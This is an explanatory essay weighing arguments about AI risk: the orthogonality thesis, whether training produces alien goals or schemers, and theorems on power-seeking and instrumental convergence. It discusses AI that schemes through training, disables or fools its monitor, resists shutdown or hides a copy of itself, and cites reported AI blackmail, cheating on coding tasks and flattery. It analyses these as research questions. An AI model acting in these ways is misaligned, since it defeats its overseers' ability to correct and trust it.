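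Hibbard's own solution is for the agent to learn a model of the world from its observations, then calculate utility from the model instead of from a signal. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness, not the sight of happy dogs. An agent that cared about things in this way would have a reason to avoid the delusion box, which would spoil its model. However, designers must describe the dogs, or the paperclips, before the agent has learned its model, and the description must match something in the model it later learns. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in every possible world, though he thinks it should work in ours. He showed that it works in two simple examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents.

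Armstrong seems to have noticed part of the difficulty. In an earlier draft he called AIXI the best agent among those that maximise a utility function, but in the published paper he makes the claim only for those that maximise a reward signal. He set aside the question of how to measure a goal. He also gave a second example, based on the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined demon, which can calculate the future of the universe. If such a demon advised an obedient agent with some goal, the pair would be about as effective as anything could be. This example doesn't depend on a reward signal, because the demon predicts events themselves, but the demon is as impossible to build as AIXI.

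### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong also turned the question round. To deny the thesis is to say that there is some goal, G, of which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm that could run in the real world has goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive training in AI.
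4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. Neither could any alien society.
6. No programme of rewards and punishments could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary pressures could produce one.

To answer the possible objection that no society would want to design an agent with a monstrous goal, Armstrong imagined a powerful and truthful being that will destroy everyone unless they produce such a design. The being also promises that nobody will ever use the design.

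Armstrong called these seven "extraordinarily strong claims", and at first sight they are. But he also said that the later claims follow from the first, so someone with a good reason to accept the first could accept the rest. By comparison, no society could trisect every angle with a ruler and compass, even in a million years, and mathematicians accept this because they have a proof. Nobody has offered a comparable proof about goals, so the list is a challenge to name a goal G and explain what rules it out. In the draft, Armstrong concluded that until someone does so, "we can assume" that the thesis holds in theory. The published version omits that sentence.

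Armstrong thought the fourth claim especially hard to believe, given what we know of human nature. People will do very strange things if they have a reason. But a society that makes paperclips under threat has survival as its final goal and paperclips only as an instrumental one, so a critic could say it isn't an example of an intelligent agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. I think the critic would be right about the definition, but the society's neighbours would lose just as much steel either way.

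### Human-level and superhuman machines

The list concerns agents that could exist, whether or not anyone could build them. Armstrong started from human beings to argue about agents that people could build. If people can build human-level AI at all, he argued, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, if only by copying that person's brain. Human goals vary widely, and he mentions saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and people who enjoyed watching executions. High intelligence doesn't seem to narrow the range much, since eminent scientists include the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

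But all of these people had human brains, and no human has ever cared only about paperclips. Armstrong therefore needed ways to extend his argument to goals that no human has had. One, which he admitted was speculative, was to copy a charity worker who is obsessed with saving distant lives and replace the copy's goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

A more developed proposal relies on the fact that people have far more varied instrumental goals than final ones. Someone threatened with a gun may put great effort into filing papers or walking dogs without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggested building a program that contains both the threatened party and the one making the threat. The first is a capable planner whose overriding goal is to survive. The second is a simple monitor that measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the planner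 if there isn't enough. The program as a whole would then pursue whatever goal the monitor measures.

But the planner's only goal is still to survive, and it would fool or disable the monitor if it could, which is the same problem as the delusion box. Armstrong answered that a planner anything like a human would come to adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That is weak support for a claim about machines in general. The proposal works better for moderately capable planners that can't get round the monitor, and Armstrong used it for planners of human-level ability.

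He used a similar combination to argue about superhuman machines. Suppose people could build an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to and then pick the best, the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, so an opponent has to explain why only agents with certain goals could have this skill. An opponent could reply that the skill can't be separated from goals, because a mind that predicts well must choose what to think about, and its goals guide that choice. The argument is also limited because the human-level AI can ask only about actions it has thought of, unless the Oracle suggests others. Even so, this is probably Armstrong's best argument about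 superintelligence, since it requires only a good predictor that can be questioned.

His other suggestions are weaker. A committee of human-level AIs could check everything a superintelligence does and make it serve G, but he conceded that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. One could also offer to pay a benevolent AI to pursue G for a day, switch it off before paying, and repeat this with a fresh copy. He acknowledged that this might not work, and a clever enough AI might well guess that it would not be paid.

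In the draft, Armstrong said that people could give a human-level AI "more or less any final goals". He weakened this to "extremely little constraint" in the published paper, though he thought his arguments made the fuller thesis more likely.

### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky's main argument, in which aliens pay people to make paperclips, doesn't require a design for an agent. The people would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky argues that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could answer the same questions by the same reasoning, because the number of paperclips a factory will make doesn't depend on who is asking or why.

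The comparison also answers the suspicion that an agent with such a narrow goal would be narrow in other ways. People working for the aliens would still grow and eat food, because they would need to stay alive to make paperclips. The agent would not need natural curiosity to study electromagnetism either. Someone who says that it would neglect physics and fall behind more curious rivals is claiming to know a better plan for making paperclips than the agent does, but an agent as intelligent as its critic can also see that physics is useful.

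A reader of the entry objected that the story seems to be about how hard it is to achieve different goals, not how hard it is to hold them. The people in it have ordinary human values and make paperclips only as a job, whereas the paperclip maximiser has no other values. Christiano suggested some ways this difference could matter. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop some of them from multiplying for their own sake. An agent that wanted only to spread its own influence could perhaps let them multiply and save the effort. Alternatively, all-purpose planning might be impossible beyond a certain point, so that the details of an agent's behaviour would have to reflect its goal from the start.

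The argument from payment does not rule out difficulties like these. A superintelligence that makes paperclips for money would face some of them too, since it also has to keep its internal processes working on the task. But if its underlying goal were one of the easy ones, it might still have less difficulty overall. The argument makes a good case that *planning* for paperclips is no harder for an agent that wants them than for one paid to make them, but it leaves open whether wanting them brings difficulties of its own.

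### Beliefs and desires

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it will rain makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. On this view, preferring the end of the world to a scratch on your finger would not be contrary to reason. Bostrom noted that Hume's theory would help the orthogonality thesis by blocking the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives.

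Bostrom gave three reasons why the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory, which is controversial. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, just as a smoker can light another cigarette while sincerely believing they ought to stop. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, since skill at planning may not require the ability to grasp moral facts. Finally, a powerful system might be so unlike a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, in which case a theory about how the two are connected would not apply to it.

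A defender needs only one of these three agents to be possible, so a critic has to rule out all of them. But Bostrom did not show that any of them could exist. A philosopher who thinks that anyone who fully understands a moral truth must act on it would reject the smoker as a counterexample because the smoker has not fully understood. The philosopher would then have to show that a machine could not become dangerously good at planning without such understanding.

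The Arbital entry relies on less of Hume's philosophy. One can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. "Which action leads to the most paperclips?" is also a factual question. A machine could therefore work only by answering such questions and taking the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It would not disagree with people about what is good, because it would never consider the question. The entry acknowledges a gap in this argument, since an agent with limited time must also decide which facts are most worth investigating. It answers that the agent can rank them by how useful they are for making paperclips.

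### The number of possible minds

Bostrom opened his case by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never asked why an insect would find her attractive. People make the same mistake when they assume that any intelligent machine would get bored with paperclips.

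Counting possible minds turns this into an argument for the thesis. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. According to the Arbital entry, a claim that at least one of them has a certain property therefore has that many chances to be true.

This argument would work for any property. It supports the existence of brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 just as well as the existence of brilliant minds that want paperclips. A large number of candidates doesn't help if something rules them all out. A commenter compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky largely accepted this objection. He wrote that, for someone who isn't already convinced, the size of the space supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, in which a mind that wants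 paperclips exists somewhere but might be feeble, hampered by other defects or very complicated to specify. He still thought the argument was useful for challenging the assumption that a machine would be a strange new kind of person.

To establish the weak form, one has to show that the mind that wants paperclips could also be highly intelligent. AIXI does this for agents with unlimited computing power, provided that something better than a reward signal fills the blank space for its goal. Armstrong's super-agent and his list make the weak form plausible for agents that could physically exist. His combined machines extend it to agents that people could build, though this support is weaker. The appeal to Hume removes an obstacle to the weak form but doesn't establish it. Only the argument from payment directly supports the strong form, and it succeeds only if an agent can hold one goal as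 easily as another.

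## Whether trained systems would end up with alien goals

A brilliant machine that wants only paperclips could be possible but unlikely, so MIRI claims separately that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Assessing that claim requires looking at how developers make AI systems. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. They then use a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the network's score on a training task. The score depends only on what the network does, and developers can't reliably infer the network's goals from the finished numbers.

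### Alien goals, concepts and inner workings

People who call AI systems alien often mean that the systems think in unfamiliar ways, which is different from having alien goals. Either can occur without the other. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have an alien goal, even though paperclips are a familiar concept. Image classifiers are an example of the reverse. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that some images fool them that would not fool a person, so they evidently do not recognise objects as people do. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike the ones they learned from. Carlsmith thinks AIs with strange motives could be safe in much the same way, though he grants that the strangeness makes their behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

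A system may contain an explicit objective that is not the system's goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine software that plans a hospital's operations. A language model suggests some plans, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that if the system could search through vastly more plans, it would find ones whose risk the second program happens to underestimate, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, as a system with the goal of avoiding lawsuits might. That seems right for software this simple, but a system that could work out the consequences of blackmail for itself might behave differently.

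### A small target

Most possible goals leave out everything that people care about. Bostrom thought that an AI's motives could be less human than those of a creature from another planet. The creature would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of them. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), a survey of the debate named after the initials of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the situation to a lottery. Someone could be confident that a machine's goals will be bad without knowing what they will be, just as you can be confident that your ticket will lose without knowing which number will win.

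Only a small share of possible goals would match human values, partly because those values are complex. People care about love, fairness, humour, discovery and much else, and none of these can stand in for the rest. What people value may also be an accident of our history. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about intelligent birds that care about having a prime number of stones in their nests. The birds find this as natural as people find the wrongness of murder.

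Yudkowsky has also argued that human values are fragile, so that losing one part may spoil the whole. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagined an agent with every human value except concern for conscious experience. It would make genuine discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He said he did not know whether such an agent is possible.

How fragile human values are depends on how they combine. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten things that people value, and it gets 0 on one and 1 on the other nine. Its overall worth is 0.9 if worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if worth is their product. Conscious experience seems to behave like a factor in a product, because most other good things need someone to experience them. Humour seems more like an item in an average, since a future without jokes would be worse than one with them but far from worthless. So probably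 only some human values are fragile in this sense.

Powerful optimisation makes any omission from an agent's values more serious. An agent that gives no weight to freedom will give up all of it for the slightest gain in something else. This reasoning assumes that the agent pursues one fixed list of values as hard as it can and that nobody can correct it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the argument would count against any change of values in our descendants, whether or not they are machines. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider changes in human values minor, perhaps because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. They could reply that our great-great-grandchildren will at least feel pain and affection much as we do. That reply is reasonable for the next few centuries, but weaker if people start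 to redesign themselves.

### What training leaves open

Training rules out most describable goals. A machine that cared only about counting sand would make a poor customer service agent, unless it had some other reason to do the job well. It therefore matters more how many goals would lead to good behaviour in training. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which could lead it to paint the barn, though it would most likely care about a mixture of such things.

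Something like this happened in a video game in 2022, when researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. *IABIED Book Review* explains that going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned exactly the same rewards, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Many bizarre goals would still have fitted the new training data, yet the AI learned to go for the coin.

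Yudkowsky and Soares think that such ambiguities will be much harder to remove from a superintelligence. Their case, which they develop in the book and in a part of the supplement called *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they do not choose the mechanisms that produce the behaviour they see.
2. Gradient descent reinforces whatever mechanisms most easily improve behaviour straight away. These will often be simple drives, not an understanding of what the developers want.
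3. The training data do not distinguish what the developers want from things that usually accompany it. For example, being helpful looks much the same as getting people to say that you are helpful.
4. The system therefore ends up with many drives, which balance in such a way that it behaves well in training.
5. When the system becomes more intelligent or gains new options, the balance shifts, and the same drives lead to different behaviour.
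6. The outcome that these drives favour most, among all those a superintelligence could bring about, will contain little that humans value.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second step with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted descendants could plan where to hide its nuts, and would probably do so more efficiently than real squirrels do. In some studies, real squirrels left more than 70% of their nuts unrecovered. But such planning takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winter before they had one, so they evolved an urge to hoard instead. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that chatbots acquired an urge to flatter people in a similar way.

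The comparison is weaker for language models because developers usually train them on an enormous amount of human writing before training them to be helpful. By then a model can already tell helpfulness from flattery in a story, whereas the squirrel's ancestors had no concept of winter that evolution could have made them care about. But a model can understand helpfulness without caring about it, and the third step still applies if the people who rate its answers reward flattery.

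The last step goes furthest beyond the evidence. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier complained that the book is full of "premises that aren't fully explained", and this step is a fair example. A jumble of drives that overlapped with human values in training could end up far from them, but it could also keep much of the overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the history of our species to argue that it would end up far away.

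### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves. It produced humans, who want sex, sweet food and company, and who invented contraception. The book describes two aliens who watch human evolution and try to predict what people will want. One expects them to care only about reproducing. The other correctly expects them to have a collection of drives that used to correlate with reproduction, and to keep those drives for their own sake even when they understand where they came from.

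Sperm banks illustrate the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want. They let men have hundreds of children without raising any of them, yet few men rush to donate. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also reports an informal online poll in which a shady superbeing offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million babies. This would spread your genes more than having 20,000 children would, but about 49% of over 1,500 respondents turned it down. At $10,000, only 30% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the figures very seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not typical of humanity and some people may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing.

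Some of the book's other examples are less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, as something that satisfies an evolved drive without serving the drive's original purpose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that people were already eating enough sugar to harm their health and fertility, so sucralose moves them closer to what evolution selected for. Nor has anyone developed a boundless appetite for it. Contraception is harder to explain away like this.

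The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, called the book's treatment of evolution excellent but noted that it leaves out several ways the comparison fails. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider one of them decisive. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent changes all the numbers that produce a network's behaviour. Barnett and his co-authors think this makes training a network more like a child's learning than like evolution, and upbringing often works as intended. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

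They are right that gradient descent gives developers much finer control than evolution had. But developers control behaviour in training, and the dispute is about which motives produce it. Children also have human brains, which evolved to pick up the norms of the people around them. A neural network starts without that advantage, though it may gain some of it by learning from human writing.

Unlike natural selection, developers also have a purpose. They can test a system in situations of their own choosing and retrain it if they dislike what it does. Dog breeding is a closer parallel in this respect. Breeders wanted animals that were gentle with people, and mostly got them. But an AI system might understand what its developers are looking for, which no dog did with its breeder.

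Human evolution is good evidence that a selection process can produce creatures with goals other than its target, but much weaker evidence that those goals would have almost nothing in common with the target. Few people care about spreading their genes for its own sake, but most love their children, and hardly anyone's ideal world has no children in it. If AIs came to care about people in a similarly partial way, their ideal world might still have people in it. But humans have had modern technology for only a few generations, and if they could one day move their minds into computers, they might give up DNA altogether and not miss it.

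### How to weight the goals

People who agree on how many goals fit a system's training data can still disagree widely about the risk, because the risk also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose ten goals fit the data equally well and only one is humane. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of getting the humane goal is 10%. If the humane goal is 20 times as likely as each of the other nine, the chance is 20/(20 + 9), or about 69%. If each of the other nine is instead 20 times as likely as the humane goal, the chance is 1/(1 + 180), or about 0.6%.

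The principle of indifference is an old rule that gives every possibility the same weight. Belrose and Pope reject it because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cm³, and the largest cube has a volume of 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8. Goals raise the same difficulty. If the nine rivals in the example are all ways of seeking approval, one could count two goals instead of ten, and the humane goal would have a 50% chance.

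Their main evidence against equal weights comes from ordinary neural networks. Researchers trained one to add numbers of up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Networks trained on this problem get new sums right. The number of ways to answer the remaining sums, rightly or wrongly, has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the sums wrong. If each were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have memorised its 992 answers and learned nothing about addition.

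Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Gradient descent therefore does not pick evenly among the networks that fit the data, and it can find one that works on new examples even when an astronomically large number of bad networks also fit.

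Belrose and Pope were responding to Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only because this will help it pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith distinguished two counting arguments. According to the strict one, schemers can have a very wide range of goals and other well-behaved systems can't, so one should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. According to the hazy one, which he finds more persuasive, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason training would avoid it. He admitted that this argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope replied that one could have argued in the same way that networks would memorise their training data.

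This reply refutes the strict argument but only weakens the hazy one. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been sensible to take the danger of memorisation seriously. The hazy argument is a reason not to dismiss a possibility that people know very little about, and it should count for less as they learn more about how training works.

In the comments, several defenders answered that no careful counting argument uses equal weights. They said that if simple patterns count for more than complicated ones, counting correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. They maintained that bad goals would still far outnumber good ones on any reasonable weighting. A critic then asked what counting adds once the weights decide the result. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 60% is still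 very good.

Another commenter gave a better reason for thinking that learning goals differs from learning arithmetic. A network that adds wrongly scores worse in training, but a capable schemer could get a perfect score with any goal, because behaving well is the best way for it to avoid correction. Training would then rule out few of the candidate goals. If the humane goal had a million rivals instead of nine, an advantage of 20 to 1 over each would give it a chance of only 0.002%, and it would need an advantage of about a million to 1 to have an even chance. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight, the humane goal's description would need to be only 20 bits shorter than its rivals' to have that advantage, though it may well be longer. The same commenter conceded that counting goals provides negligible evidence of doom if, for other reasons, AIs are not going to scheme.

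Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a precise inner goal that could be counted. A frog that snaps at flies could equally be described as snapping at small black dots. Nothing in its evolution determined which description is correct, because the frog gets fed either way. On their view, a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, and a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. The worry remains, however, because this view leaves open how a system would behave if it had far more power than it had in training, and we may not be able to predict that from a million well-behaved answers in a chat window.

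Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism of the counting argument can't support a figure that low, just as learning that your only argument for rain was bad shouldn't make you almost certain that it will stay dry. They also briefly give some positive reasons, including evidence that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could succeed. This evidence is relevant but far too indirect to justify odds of 1,000 to 1.

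### Design and inheritance

Counting possible goals is most useful to someone who knows nothing about where a machine came from. Someone who knows more can ask, as Bostrom does, what goals the designers intend, which is a good guide if the designers are competent. He also suggested that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit that person's goals, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. He did not say how likely either route was.

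Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers are competent in this sense. The second route applies only loosely to language models, since they are not copies of anyone's brain, but they begin by learning to imitate human writing, and some theorists think they absorb human values from it. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model that can imitate good people can usually imitate bad ones. Imitation could still make humane goals much easier to specify, because, as Christiano's point about the envelope suggests, an agent can hold a long goal indirectly. Human values may be far too complex to write down, but a system that already has a concept of them might need only a short pointer to it. The danger is that training attaches the pointer to a similar concept, such as what people approve of.

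Both sides claim that AI misbehaviour supports their view. In another part of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs steer in alien directions that mostly coincide with being helpful. Their evidence includes AIs that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users to an absurd degree. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all thoroughly human. They have a point, because a system that had picked up human vices from human writing would do the same things. But a system that had learned to seek approval would probably also flatter users, at least, and neither explanation implies that the system's goals are good.

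Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of friendly AIs to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because we trust the coworker based on long experience of people, very few of whom are poisoners. We have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines.

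Yudkowsky and Soares think that unusual cases are the best evidence about an AI's drives, because a system that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would behave alike in ordinary cases. The most informative test would give the AI a real chance to take control, which nobody can do safely. They infer that developers must get an AI's goals right before it has that much power. Barnett and colleagues argue that AIs will pass through many intermediate degrees of power, and that developers can find and correct faults along the way. They compare this to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down today but could not conquer the world. Such corrections would help a great deal if the faults at each stage resemble those that matter at the next, but much less if a more capable system has learned to hide them.

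## Whether alien goals would make an AI hostile

If developers do end up with a superintelligence whose goals are alien, the argument for catastrophe predicts conflict from indifference rather than hatred. Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir don't hate the voles that live there. They want the water and give the voles no weight in the decision.

Indifference is less threatening than hatred in one respect. A machine that hated people would seek them out, whereas an indifferent one would harm them only if they had something it could use or could get in its way. People on Earth occupy land and use energy that a machine could use, and they could switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. Such interference would matter even to a machine that needed very few resources.

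Some alien goals would give an AI almost nothing to gain from people. An AI that wanted only to count the sand on one beach and then stop might finish without anyone noticing. Inferring hostility from alien goals therefore requires the further claim that most goals give an agent reason to want the same few things, and that people are an obstacle to getting them.

### Common means to different ends

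Omohundro called these drives, and Bostrom called them convergent instrumental values. Both had in mind the means that a planning agent would choose for almost any purpose, rather than urges like hunger. The usual list includes survival, keeping one's final goals, acquiring resources and information, thinking better, and keeping options open. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Keeping one's goals is more controversial, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents would tend to do it.

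One can also infer that a planner exists from the means it uses. The Arbital entry *instrumental convergence* gives the hypothetical example of people finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, they could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables would serve so many purposes.

Bostrom stated his thesis with conditions that people often omit. A convergent value is one that would help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. This allows for exceptions. For example, survival doesn't help a machine that wants a job done and knows that its replacement would do it equally well, and money doesn't help where there is nothing to buy. The thesis would be much more useful if someone could show how wide the range is, and several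 people have tried to do so mathematically.

### Two doors

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. The first leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay permanently. The second leads to a room where the agent can choose among three other end states. The agent's goals are unknown, so the example assumes that the reward for each end state is an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent that wants the best one will choose the second door with probability 3/4. If the first door stands for shutdown and the second leads to 99 end states, the probability is 99%.

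Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad explains, they allowed any beliefs about an agent's rewards, rather than assuming independent draws, and then considered every way of swapping those rewards among the states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states above. The highest reward is behind the second door in 18 of them and behind the first in the other six. One theorem generalises this to any two actions that lead to separate regions the agent can't enter in any other way, provided that the larger region contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Entering the larger region is then optimal under at least as many of the swaps as entering the smaller one.

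A companion theorem concerns power, which Turner and his co-authors defined as follows:

power of a state = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V − R]

V is the total reward that an agent in that state can get by acting as well as possible, and R is the part that comes from being in the state now. Subtracting R leaves only what the agent can still influence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The average is over the goals the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the room behind the first door has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room behind the second has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three. The theorem is that a state with more options has at least as much power under most swaps.

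Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that is shut down has only one possible end state. Turner and his co-authors concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorems leave out

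These results describe optimal behaviour, given a reward for each state. A trained network may not behave optimally for any simple set of rewards, and the model does not represent training. Anyone applying the model to a trained system must also assume that the system's goals are something like a random swap of rewards between states.

Thorstad challenges that assumption with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be four actions and 24 ways to arrange their values, and 18 of these would favour a crime. The counting works as it did for the two doors, but it does not show that Thorstad is probably a criminal, or even that he was lucky not to become one, because his upbringing did not assign him values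 by shuffling them.

A defender can fairly answer that people know a lot about how philosophers turn out and very little about how superintelligences do. In complete ignorance, a random swap might be a reasonable place to start. But then the theorem has the same weakness as the counting arguments about training, because its result is only a starting point that evidence about how developers choose and train their systems could move a long way in either direction.

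Thorstad's other main objection concerns what counts as one option. Suppose the first of the two doors leads to nine end states instead of one, and in each the machine does nothing except count a different number of sheep. Nine of the twelve end states are now behind the first door, so the machine will choose it with probability 3/4. Thorstad calls a region like this Dreamland. If the theorem were a good guide to real machines, developers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

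Nobody would rely on that, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and nine states that always have equal rewards count as one. But a defender who says this can no longer argue from the number of states alone, and has to say which states the agent would regard as different. Defenders could plausibly say that control of a planet offers outcomes that differ in value under most goals, whereas Dreamland doesn't. They may well be right, but this is a claim about agents' goals, which the theorem can't establish.

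A machine could also resist shutdown without taking over. It could hide a copy of itself so that people could not switch it off, then leave them alone. To infer that it would disempower everyone, one has to argue that nothing less would keep the machine safe. Turner and his co-authors did not argue this at length.

### When more power is better

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the claim about power is partly true. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he tries to state it without assuming that the agent collects rewards over time. His agents care only about final outcomes. He picks their utility functions at random, using a method that favours no outcome, rules nothing out and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

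On the simplest version of this, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it could do everything it could do in the other, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more than 50% likely to choose the situation with more power. This supports some of the items on Bostrom's list, because neither surviving nor receiving free information can leave an agent with fewer possibilities. An agent that survives could still do nothing, which would lead to roughly the same outcome as its destruction, and an agent that receives free information could ignore it.

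A stricter version requires the range to expand in every direction, as it might if an agent got enough money or computing power to improve its chances at whatever it tried. Every agent with any preferences would choose this expansion, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Real choices seldom look like either of these, because nearly every action rules something out. Tarsney shows that when two ranges of options contain different things, comparing their sizes does not always reveal which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In one example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down gives the agent a choice between two gambles. Both have a 1/6 chance of C, but one has a 1/2 chance of B and the other a 2/3 chance. Going down offers more options, but they only help an agent that prefers B to A, so a random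 agent is equally likely to go up or down.

Sometimes neither of two situations gives an agent more power in a sense that would predict which it will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one room, an agent can eliminate any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and thinks three outcomes are perfect and one is terrible, will choose the first room, where it can rule out the terrible outcome instead of facing a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that is hard to please, and thinks only one outcome is any good, will choose the second room, where it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. So predicting which room an agent will choose requires some knowledge of what kind of goals it has.

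The exception is an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both the easy-going agent and the demanding one would want such power. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts a good deal about agents with a real chance of getting it, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Convergence may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems would be random.

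One agent's power, in his sense, doesn't always reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict only when they want different things and won't give way.

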